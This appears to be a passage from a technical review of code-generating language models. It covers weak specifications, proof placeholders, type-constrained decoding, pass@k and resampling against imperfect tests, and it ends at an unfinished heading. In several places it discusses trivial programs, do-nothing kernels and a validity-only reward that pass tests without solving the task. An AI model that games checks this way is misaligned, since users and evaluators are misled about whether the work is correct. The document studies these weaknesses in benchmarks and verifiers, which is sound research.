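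Bursuc and colleagues also read five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications for these solved tasks were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. So in nearly a quarter of these successes, the model had proved something other than what was intended because the task itself was faulty. Weak specifications are probably less common in the benchmark as a whole, since they are easier to satisfy and so more likely to appear among solved tasks. Bursuc and colleagues don't treat a trivial solution to a weak specification as cheating.

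Authors can check for weak specifications before giving them to a model. Breen and colleagues tried programs that returned a constant or an empty output on 234 of their 250 tasks, and none verified. The same check would have exposed the faulty specification for removing duplicates. It would miss a sorting task that required only a permutation of the input, because a program could pass by returning the input unchanged, and the check tries only constant and empty outputs.

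*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests specifications with wrong answers. Each of its 189 Lean tasks comes with wrong outputs that the specification must reject, usually about 12. One task is to remove the item at position 2 (counting from 0) from `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`. The correct output is `[1, 2, 4, 5]`, and the specification must reject `[1, 2, 4]`, `[2, 2, 4, 5]` and `[1, 2, 4, 4]`. For the sorting task, the wrong output `[]` for the input `[3, 1, 2]` would show that it is not enough to require the output to be in order. The method depends on someone thinking of wrong answers that expose the specification's gaps, but it takes little effort and doesn't require a proof.

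### What a proof leaves open

If the checker is sound and the proof has no gaps, the program satisfies its specification on every allowed input. This rules out several kinds of empty program that pass tests, such as one that returns a constant that happens to be correct for the test inputs, or one that uses a shortcut that works only on those inputs. But the proof can't show that the specification matches what the user wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the code has a specification, and whether that specification expresses the intended behaviour. A Dafny method with no `ensures` clause can pass the first check without any guarantee about its output.

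A proof also doesn't cover anything the specification omits, such as speed. Breen and colleagues converted their verified solutions to Python and ran the original competition tests. Of 127 solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the conversion, but the models had also chosen methods that were easy to verify and slow to run.

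### Using `sorry` to build a proof

Placeholders can also help a model to finish a proof, because they separate the steps that work from those that don't. Here is a small example:

```lean
theorem find_a (a : Nat) (h : 2 * a + 3 = 11) : a = 4 := by
  have h1 : 2 * a = 8 := by sorry
  omega
```

The last line calls `omega`, an automatic solver for whole-number arithmetic, which uses h1 to show that a is 4. Lean accepts that step, so only h1 is left to prove.

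Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *APOLLO*, automated this method:

1. A model writes a complete proof, and a set of rules fixes common syntax errors.
2. Lean reports the steps that fail. The system deletes each faulty line or block, or replaces it with `sorry`, until the file compiles with only warnings.
3. Automatic solvers try to fill each gap.
4. Each remaining gap becomes a small theorem of its own, and the model tries to prove it in the same way.
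5. The system puts the pieces back together and checks that no `sorry` or `admit` remains.

In one example, the first draft had six gaps. The solvers filled four, and the model filled the other two after one more round.

Ospanov and colleagues tested APOLLO on 244 competition problems from miniF2F. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the number of samples per problem in brackets. For APOLLO, the number of samples is an average.

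| Model | Without APOLLO | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7% (25,600) | 65.6% (362) |
| Kimina-Prover 7B | 70.8% (1,024) | 75.0% (307) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 84.9% (128) | 84.9% (63) |
| o3-mini | 24.6% (32) | 40.2% (8) |

The three specialised provers benefited mainly by needing far fewer samples. The paper also reports that o3-mini rose from 3.3%, but that figure is for a single sample, so the 32-sample result is a fairer comparison.

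Isolating gaps accounts for only part of the improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini improved most in the first round, when the system corrected the model's many syntax errors and ran the solvers. The method also has to start from a sound outline. If the draft relies on a false intermediate claim, no proof can fill that gap, and the model has to find a different approach.

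## How common are type and syntax errors, and can they be prevented?

Type errors far outnumber syntax errors in some studies, while syntax errors are more common in others. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), six open models wrote short functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. But syntax errors caused 53% to 85% of compilation failures in *HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to speed up scientific programs. Syntax errors were also the most common failure in Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models had no help, about 83% of their failures in Cangjie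 came from using the syntax of other languages.

These shares don't show how often code fails to compile, so the table gives both figures.

| Code | Samples that failed to compile | Syntax errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript, short functions | 8.8% | 6% |
| C and C++, one processor core | 9.0% | 85.2% |
| C and C++, several cores | 20.8% | 80.5% |
| CUDA, graphics chips | 35.2% | 53.4% |
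| Cangjie, no help with the language | 94.2% | 83.9% |

The TypeScript failure rate covers functions written from a description, while the 6% is an average that also includes translation and repair tasks. The Cangjie share covers all failures, but nearly all of them were compilation errors.

### Why the share of syntax errors varies so much

Part of the difference comes from definitions. Mündler and colleagues used a parser to identify syntax errors and counted everything else the compiler reported as a type error. Their 94% therefore includes functions that can end without returning a value and undeclared names, as well as operations on the wrong kind of value. They also cut off each reply after its last complete block of code, which removed explanations that would not have parsed.

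The task in HPC-Bench makes type errors less likely. A model receives the slowest part of an existing program, along with the helper functions, type definitions and headers that this part needs. It rewrites that part, and the benchmark pastes the new version back into the file. The model has fewer chances to use something undefined, but one unmatched brace can cause syntax errors in the rest of the file.

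Cui and colleagues also define syntax errors broadly, including misplaced instructions to the compiler. For example, `#pragma omp parallel for` tells a C compiler to divide a loop among several cores, and the loop has to come immediately after it. If a model declares a variable between the two, the compiler rejects the program, even though each line is valid by itself.

The totals combine samples from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder. Dividing each type of failure by all samples gives a clearer picture than the shares:

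| Share of all samples | One core | Several cores | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 7.7% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Type error or missing declaration | 0.6% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Malformed reply | 0.7% | 0.7% | 12.0% |

Syntax errors were more than twice as common in the graphics-chip code as in the single-core code, but they made up a much smaller share of failures. This was mainly because many more replies contained ordinary prose or leftover markers where the code should have been.

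When writing Cangjie, the models mostly used syntax from languages they were better at. They left out the parentheses that Cangjie requires around a condition, wrote Python loops such as `for i in range(n)`, or used Rust's notation for anonymous functions. Cheng and colleagues labelled only the first failure in each sample, so they didn't count type errors further down.

Older models often produced syntax errors because the length limit cut their code short. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding and colleagues (2023) traced most of the Python completions that did not parse to this cause.

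### Errors in C, C++, Java and Rust

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) has the largest collection of failures. It classifies 86,726 code samples, of which 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 crashed. Seven models wrote the samples for 1,651 programming-contest problems in four languages. The models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to GPT-4.1-mini and the open model GPT-oss-120b.

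GPT-4.1-mini assigned the error labels. Two people also labelled 300 compilation failures, and the model's labels exactly matched theirs for 84% of the C programs and 91% of the programs in each of the other languages. The table covers code written under the plain prompt and shows shares of labels, not programs, because a program could have several labels.

| Compilation error | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
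|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | 20.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Missing import | 56.6% | 8.1% | 35.5% | 20.5% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| Ownership or lifetime error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Number of labels | 6,706 | 3,611 | 6,850 | 12,942 |

In a typical missing-import error, a C++ program uses the type `uint32_t` without the line that loads its definition. C and C++ need such a line for almost everything, including printing, whereas Java and Rust load their most common features automatically. Ownership and lifetime errors occur when code breaks Rust's rules about which part of a program may use or change a value at a given time.

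Type mismatches make up a high share of Java's errors mostly because Java had few missing imports. The number of mismatches was similar in Java (1,551), C (1,497) and C++ (1,358). Models made more of these errors in Rust (5,616).

The table has no row for syntax errors because Nogueira and colleagues removed that category, which they thought overlapped with more specific ones. They also removed a category for missing brackets and commas, so a missing bracket would now belong under "other", which accounts for only 1.6% to 3.6% of labels. That suggests pure syntax errors were rare, but GPT-4.1-mini often missed errors that belonged under "other", so the true figure could be higher.

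The collection contains only failures, so these are shares of errors, not rates among all programs. But each model attempted the same problems the same number of times, so error counts are comparable across models. In C++, 30 of the 102 labels for GPT-oss-120b were type mismatches (29.4%). The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had a smaller share (23.4%) but more mismatches (227).

#### Do harder problems cause more type errors?

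Type mismatches rose from 29.4% of compilation labels on the easiest problems to 34.7% at the third of four difficulty levels. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to longer programs, which have more variables and function calls to keep consistent. In their counts, missing imports became less common over the same levels, which could also explain the rise, since the shares must add up to 100%.

| Share of compilation labels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
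|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatches | 29.4% | 34.6% | 34.7% | 34.0% |
| Missing imports | 38.9% | 29.3% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Type mismatches, leaving out missing imports | 48.1% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 45.8% |

When missing imports are excluded, the share of type mismatches no longer rises, but the share of undeclared variables still rises from 7.2% at level 0 to 12.4% at level 2. The explanation about longer programs therefore fits undeclared variables better. These figures don't show whether type mismatches became more frequent per program, because calculating that would require the number of programs attempted at each level.

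#### Crashes and compilation rates

Among crashes, the most common error in C++, Java and C was reading outside the bounds of a list or array, at 45.5% to 60.0% of labels. In Rust, the most common was numeric overflow (44.0%), which happens when a result is too large for its type. Overflow accounted for no more than 5.4% in the other languages. This difference doesn't show that models make more overflow errors in Rust, because Rust's debug mode stops the program when a number overflows, while programs in the other languages usually continue with a wrong value.

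*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for compilation failure rates. In it, six models translated 2,653 C programs into Rust. On the first attempt, 21.0% of GPT-4o's translations failed to compile, compared with 71.0% of Llama 3's. The most common errors were mismatched types and missing traits. A trait is a set of operations that a type has to support, such as those needed to print it. Farrukh and colleagues counted only errors that Rust's compiler labels with an error code. Most Rust syntax errors have no such code, so this study can't show how common they were either.

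### Temperature

Sampling temperature also affects how much code is valid. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a valid token has a probability of 90% and an invalid one 10%. At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks the invalid token one time in ten. At 0.5, it does so about one time in 82, and at 0.1, almost never.

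Small risks add up over a whole program. If each of 200 tokens has an independent 0.05% chance of making the program invalid, about 9.5% of programs will be invalid. Doubling the chance per token to 0.1% raises that to about 18%.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured this with the same models as Mündler and colleagues. They ran the TypeScript version of HumanEval ten times at each of three temperatures. The table shows the share of programs that did not compile.

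| Model | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.2% | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 7.4% | 6.7% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 1.7% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Nearly all of the increase came between temperatures 0.5 and 1.0, and it was small for Qwen. Correctness also fell at the highest temperature. CodeLlama solved 50.3% of tasks at 0.1 and 40.8% at 1.0, while Qwen solved 82.3% and 81.5%.

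Lowering the temperature can't remove every error. At a temperature of 0.1, the sampler nearly always picks the most probable token, but Gemma's code still failed to compile 8.2% of the time. In those programs, the invalid token was usually the most probable one. A low temperature also makes repeated samples more alike.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

A short summary of the grammar can prevent many errors in a language that a model handles poorly. Cheng and colleagues wrote a 2,146-token summary for Cangjie, covering 20 topics such as loops, conditions and classes, and added it to the prompt for each of their 248 tasks. The share of GPT-5's programs that compiled rose from 5.2% to 58.1%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 4.8% to 50.4%.

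The next table combines all six models and shows how the errors changed as a share of all samples.

| First failure | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed syntax | 80% | 19% |
| Misused or non-existent library function | 12% | 22% |
| Type error, or a change to a fixed value | 2% | 10% |
| Any failure | 95% | 63% |

Library and type errors became more common, probably because more programs got past the parser and failed later. The summary covered the grammar but not the whole standard library.

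Cheng and colleagues tried a search tool that added passages from Cangjie projects or the official documentation to the prompt, but it helped less than the summary. Borrowed syntax made up 57% to 61% of the failures with the search tool, compared with about 30% for the summary.

Showing the model a correct solution in another language can even make its results worse. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-5 solved 64.0% with the summary alone but only 44.5% when the prompt also contained a working Python solution. The share of programs that compiled fell by a similar amount, from 67.1% to 45.1%, so the Python code probably led the model to revert to Python syntax.

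Prompts can also reduce errors in familiar languages. When Nogueira and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning before the code, missing imports in C++ fell by about 1,400, from 56.6% to 40.7% of the compilation labels, but errors of other kinds rose by about 600. Many editing tools can add missing imports automatically, which is more reliable than changing the prompt.

### How type-constrained decoding works

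A prompt can only make errors less likely. *Constrained decoding* blocks them by checking each token before it becomes part of the program. Several earlier tools did this for grammar. Mündler and colleagues extended the method to types, and their main example is this unfinished function:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
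```

The function should report whether a piece of text is a whole number. Its second line converts the text to a number and stores it in `num`. The last line passes `num` to `parseInt`, which expects text. The program can still become valid only if the next part turns `num` back into text. The table shows five possible continuations.

| Next text | Problem | Grammar check | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|
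| `;` | The bracket is still open | blocked | blocked |
| `ber` | The name becomes `number`, which doesn't exist | allowed | blocked |
| `()` | It calls a number as if it were a function | allowed | blocked |
| `, 10)` | `parseInt` receives a number instead of text | allowed | blocked |
| `.toString()` | None | allowed | allowed |

Without the type check, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With the check, generation works like this:

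1. The model computes a probability for each token, and the sampler draws one.
2. A *prefix check* tests whether the program so far, with the new token added, could still become a valid program. An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it rejects any program that is incomplete. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a parser that reads one character at a time and keeps track of the declared names, their types and the type needed at the current position.
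3. If the current expression has the wrong type, a *type search* looks for operations that would lead to the right one. Here, a number has a `toString` function, and calling that function gives text, so `.toString` may follow `num`.
4. If the token passes, it becomes part of the program. If not, the sampler sets its probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.
5. The model can end the program only when the program is complete and all its types are correct.

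To illustrate the fourth step, suppose that each continuation is one token and that `, 10)` has a probability of 60%, `.toString()` has 30% and the other blocked options have 10% in total. After the check blocks everything except `.toString()`, the probability of `.toString()` rises to 100%. The model doesn't need to have learned the rule, but it does have to continue sensibly from a token that was not the most probable.

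When Gemma 2 2B wrote HumanEval solutions, the check accepted the first token sampled at each step 99.4% of the time. Across the models, checking increased the median time per task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, though Mündler and colleagues had not optimised the implementation for speed.

The type check can also force a model to add code. DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, with a loop that returned the first divisor it found. If the input was negative, the function could end without returning anything, which TypeScript's rules don't allow. The check prevented the model from ending the function until it added another statement, and it added `return 1`. The check requires the function to return a number but doesn't verify that 1 is correct.

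### Does it lead to more correct programs?

Mündler and colleagues reported that when models wrote functions from descriptions, type constraints removed 74.8% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Removing every syntax error would have cut compilation errors by only 9.0% and 4.8%. Type constraints also raised the number of correct programs by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, depending on the task. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, the share of correct programs rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

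Biagiola and colleagues used the same type checker and got the opposite result. Correctness was lower with the constraints in all 24 comparisons of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. These are the results for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval:

| Temperature | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
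|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 81.9% | 75.1% | 97.6% | 94.6% |
| 1.0 | 81.5% | 74.7% | 97.2% | 94.2% |

The constraints reduced the share of programs that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues conclude that type constraints generally improve validity, but their figures support this only for weaker models. Constrained code compiled more often than unconstrained code in nine of the 24 comparisons, seven of which involved Gemma 2 2B or CodeLlama. At a temperature of 1.0, for example, the constraints raised CodeLlama's compilation rate from 85.5% to 92.0%.

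#### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that the studies applied the constraints to different programs. Mündler and colleagues first let each model write without constraints, then regenerated only the programs that failed to compile, this time with constraints. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so replacing it could not lower the score. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program, including those that would have been fine without them.

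Mündler and colleagues chose this procedure because their checker covers only part of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate the effect of one that covered all of it. Their result is a fair measure of a practical method, which is to let the model write freely, compile the code, and use constraints only if compilation fails. It doesn't show that constraining every program would help.

The comparison also lacks a control group that got a second attempt without constraints. Programs that failed to compile got a second attempt with constraints, so some of the improvement might have come from simply trying again.

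Strong models have little to gain on such short tasks. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 1,020 programs across the two benchmarks, and 36 did not compile. The constrained attempt made 21 of those compile, and 15 of the 21 were correct, which added only 1.5 percentage points to the overall score. Larger gains are more likely on harder tasks or in stricter languages, where more code fails to compile. The usual alternative is to send the compiler's error message back to the model.

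#### Valid programs that the checker rejects

A type checker for constrained decoding is *sound* if it accepts only valid programs, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The TypeScript checker is close to sound but far from complete. For example, it doesn't support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file.

Biagiola and colleagues tested how much this matters on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and the real TypeScript compiler had accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

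In one HumanEval task, the function has to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) from 1 to n. Without constraints, the model called `isPalindrome(i)` and defined `isPalindrome` further down, which TypeScript allows. With constraints, the checker blocked that name because the function didn't exist yet. The model had already written `is`, so it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". It then tried to write the missing logic in another function, which nothing called.

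The result compiled but was wrong. `isNaN` is false for every whole number, so if both counts depend on it, the function returns `[0, 0]` for every n. The checker would then have produced a trivial program while preventing a supposed type error.

Sometimes the model never recovers after the checker blocks its preferred token. It may repeat the same text until it reaches the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. Mündler and colleagues saw this too. When their checker stopped CodeLlama from sorting a single number, the model converted the number to text, then added one text operation after another without finishing the line.

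These timeouts explain only part of the drop in correctness. At a temperature of 0.1, 3.5% of Qwen's constrained programs ran out of tokens or time, but correctness fell by 10 percentage points. Crashes in the checker caused some of the other failures. Even among programs that compiled, 79.5% of the constrained ones were correct, compared with 83.9% of the unconstrained ones.

Biagiola and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to their own finished programs. On average, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22.5% of tasks at temperature 0.1 and 15.5% at temperature 1.0. A higher temperature makes unconstrained code more varied too, so the two sets differ less. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference disappeared on tasks where both methods gave a correct answer, which suggests that the constraints do little harm when the checker accepts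 the program the model would have written anyway.

#### Training the model to suit the checker

Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models to write code that the checker accepts. The reward was 1 if the checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise, whether or not the program worked. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. For Gemma 2 2B, the two scores became almost equal, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

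The training used tasks from the same benchmarks as the final test, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks. Rewarding validity alone also has a weakness, because `return 0` would earn the full reward for any function that returns a number.

### A checker that accepts every valid file

To test a complete checker, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a format for settings files with lines such as `port = 8080`. Its grammar is small enough for a checker to cover fully. They gave three models 100 descriptions of settings files and counted how often the output exactly matched the reference file.

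| Model | Unconstrained | Complete checker | No space allowed before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete checker helped Gemma, the weakest model, most, reducing its share of invalid files from 41.1% to 12.8%. Most of the remaining failures were files that ran on until they reached the token limit, which the checker didn't always prevent. Qwen3-Coder-Next made almost no syntax errors without the checker, so it had little room to improve.

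The last column shows that a small gap in the checker can do a lot of damage. Biagiola and colleagues changed one rule so that the checker rejected the optional space before an equals sign. A model could still express everything by writing `port= 8080`, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell by 97%, and almost all its attempts ran out of tokens or time. Banning comments or names with dots in them had no such effect. A gap therefore matters most when it affects something the model writes very often.

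TOML has no functions or variables, and the checker covered only its grammar, so this result doesn't show that a complete type checker for TypeScript would work as well. Such a checker would also be hard to build. When a program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the checker can't determine whether the model will define it later, so it has to block some valid programs or allow some invalid ones.

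Biagiola and colleagues recommend blocking because it guarantees that every finished program is valid. Their results give a reason to prefer allowing when a compiler will check the code anyway. The compiler will report a call to a function that the model never defines, but if the checker blocks a valid call, the model may write a different program that compiles and gives the wrong answer.

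## What happens when more independent samples are drawn?

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. It doesn't improve the individual samples, so the share of degenerate ones stays the same if the prompt and temperature don't change. It also gives wrong programs more chances to pass the verifier, so the benefit depends on how good the verifier is.

### How to estimate pass@k

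The simplest way to measure pass@10 would be to draw ten samples for each task and record whether any of them passes, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, and count how many pass, c. They then calculate the probability that a random group of k samples would include at least one that passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

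C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples pass and k is 3. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%.

The chance that at least one of three samples passes can be estimated from the pass rate of 20% as 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because overestimating the pass rate raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

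Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature rises with k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied samples are more useful when only one has to be right. If a study changes the temperature along with k, the share of invalid code may change too.

### Which rates change with k?

Suppose each sample has a 2% chance of containing a placeholder body. Drawing more samples doesn't change the expected share that contain one, but it raises the chance of seeing at least one. With k independent samples, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance for a single sample, here 0.02.

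| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples with a placeholder | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one sample has a placeholder | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |

A researcher who reads 100 samples per task will therefore find a placeholder on most tasks, even though the model rarely writes one.

Scores that require only one success can hide frequent failures in the same way. *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026) uses compile@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts compiles. If 60% of attempts fail to compile, compile@5 is 92%. The paper also uses pass^k, the probability that all k attempts pass, which is a better guide for someone who needs the model to work every time. If 40% of attempts pass, pass^5 is only 1%.

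#### Failures are uneven across tasks

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k can be badly wrong if p is an average over different tasks. In Fetanat's second run, 0.40% of the original model's answers were invalid. If every problem had the same risk, about 40% of the 421 problems would have had at least one invalid answer in 128 attempts. Only 58 problems (14%) did, and the worst tenth of the problems accounted for 92.6% of the invalid answers.

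The model trained on a judge gave invalid answers 66.9% of the time. If that rate applied equally to every problem, 128 invalid answers in a row would be practically impossible, but all 128 answers were invalid on 105 problems (25%). Drawing more samples would be unlikely to help much on those problems.

Correct answers are also spread unevenly across problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed existing answers to MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

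### Why trivial programs can seem to become more common

Researchers often study the failures on tasks that a model still hasn't solved after k attempts. The mix of those failures can change with k even if the model doesn't. Suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with these chances for each sample:

| | Correct | Type error | Trivial program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 50% | 40% | 10% |
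| Hard task | 1% | 20% | 79% |

With one sample per task, 50% of the easy tasks and 99% of the hard ones remain unsolved. The trivial share of the failures is (10 + 79) / (50 + 99), or about 60%. With more samples, the easy tasks drop out:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks still unsolved | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Hard tasks still unsolved | 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Trivial programs among failures on unsolved tasks | 60% | 73% | 80% |
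| Trivial programs among all samples | 44.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |

With ten attempts, the model solves nearly all the easy tasks, which removes most of the type errors on those tasks from the count. The third row alone therefore doesn't show that the model gives up more often when it has more attempts.

The effect can also make a defect seem more common as k grows. This would happen with type errors if hard tasks mostly produced them. Comparing several models has a similar effect, because tasks that every model fails are harder than average. Studies can avoid the problem by also reporting each defect as a share of all samples.

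### Published rates at different values of k

No published study seems to report the rates of trivial programs, placeholder bodies and type errors at several values of k, the number of samples drawn. The closest figures come from work on Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. *VeriGRAG* (2025) and *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) both report the probability that at least one of k samples is valid code (the syntax score) and the probability that at least one works (the functional score). Both papers give these scores at k = 1 and k = 5.

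At k = 1, the syntax score is the share of samples that are valid, but at k = 5 it is the share of tasks with at least one valid sample among five. The gap between the syntax and functional scores is then the share of tasks for which the model wrote valid code but none that worked. That code could be anything from an empty circuit to one with a small mistake.

Syntax scores are also becoming less common. *VERIRL* (2025) leaves them out because syntax errors in Verilog have become relatively rare.

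Other studies report success by the number of samples, k, but not the types of failure. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) uses Compilation@k, which measures whether any of k attempts compiles. Cui and colleagues plot two measures of speed against k but break down failures only by type of hardware. For programs run on one processor core, extra samples helped more with finding a faster program than with finding the first one that was fast enough.

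A study that has already drawn 200 samples per task could fill this gap without drawing more, by labeling each sample and then calculating every rate for any k up to 200.

### Accepting the first program that passes

Many systems keep drawing samples until one passes the tests, then return it. Suppose that 5% of samples are correct, 1% are trivial programs that the tests wrongly accept, and the tests reject the other 94%. The chance of returning a trivial program within k attempts is 1/6 × (1 − 0.94^k), because one in six accepted programs is trivial.

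| Result | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 5% | 38.4% | 83.2% |
| Trivial program | 1% | 7.7% | 16.6% |
| Nothing | 94% | 53.9% | 0.2% |

With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts would give a correct program 99.4% of the time. Here the limit is 83.3%, however many samples the model draws. Iyengar gives the general formula for N samples:

chance of returning a correct program = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

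Here s is the share of samples that the verifier accepts, and a is the share that are both accepted and correct. The second part of the formula approaches 1 as N grows, so a / s is the ceiling. The formula also applies to a system that draws all N samples before picking one of the accepted programs at random.

Now suppose that the model can't solve the task, but 1% of its samples are trivial programs that pass the tests. The chance of returning one is 1% after one attempt, 9.6% after ten and 63.4% after 100. Every program the system returns is wrong. If a benchmark used the same tests for scoring, the model's pass@100 on this task would be 63.4%.

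If a benchmark has equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the returned programs also become less reliable as k grows. Trivial programs make up 29% of those returned at k = 1, 31% at k = 10 and 49% at k = 100. The solvable tasks get an accepted program early, and most of the later acceptances come from tasks with no correct samples.

### How much do imperfect tests limit resampling?

Early results made repeated sampling look very promising. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues from GitHub projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On CodeContests, which consists of competition problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which had probably seen less code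 in training, solved none of these competition problems even with 10,000 attempts.

*KernelBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPU kernels. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a correct kernel that ran faster than PyTorch on 4% of second-level tasks with one sample and on 37% with 100. Extra samples had little effect on tasks the model was very unlikely to solve. Some of the improvement may not be real, because kernels that do no work can pass the benchmark's checks.

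Brown and colleagues also found that their tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues could give different results on the same program. For example, some programs returned items in no fixed order and passed only on some runs. With 250 attempts, a model has many chances to pass this way. The results were similar when Brown and colleagues removed these issues, so the inconsistent tests didn't explain the overall improvement.

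#### The ceiling in practice

In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept or reject samples, then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests to measure how many were wrong. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted. In many cases, a weak model could not match a strong model's single-sample score, no matter how many samples were drawn.

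The study's results cover wrong programs in general, so they don't show how often trivial programs pass. The researchers inspected ten false positives and found logical errors, missed edge cases and slow code. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that later acceptances were less reliable than early ones. They explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B:

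- 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of samples on them are correct;
- 42% of tasks are hard, and 13% of samples on them are correct;
- the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

The table applies their formulas to the first three attempts. Each row assumes that the tests rejected all the earlier samples.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Accepts a correct program | Accepts a wrong program |
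|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. By the third attempt, the system is more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if drawing more samples takes no time or compute.

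Stroebl and colleagues ran a similar calculation on real samples from four models. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero. The results varied by model. As attempts increased, the share of wrong programs rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

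#### Do stronger models fool tests more often?

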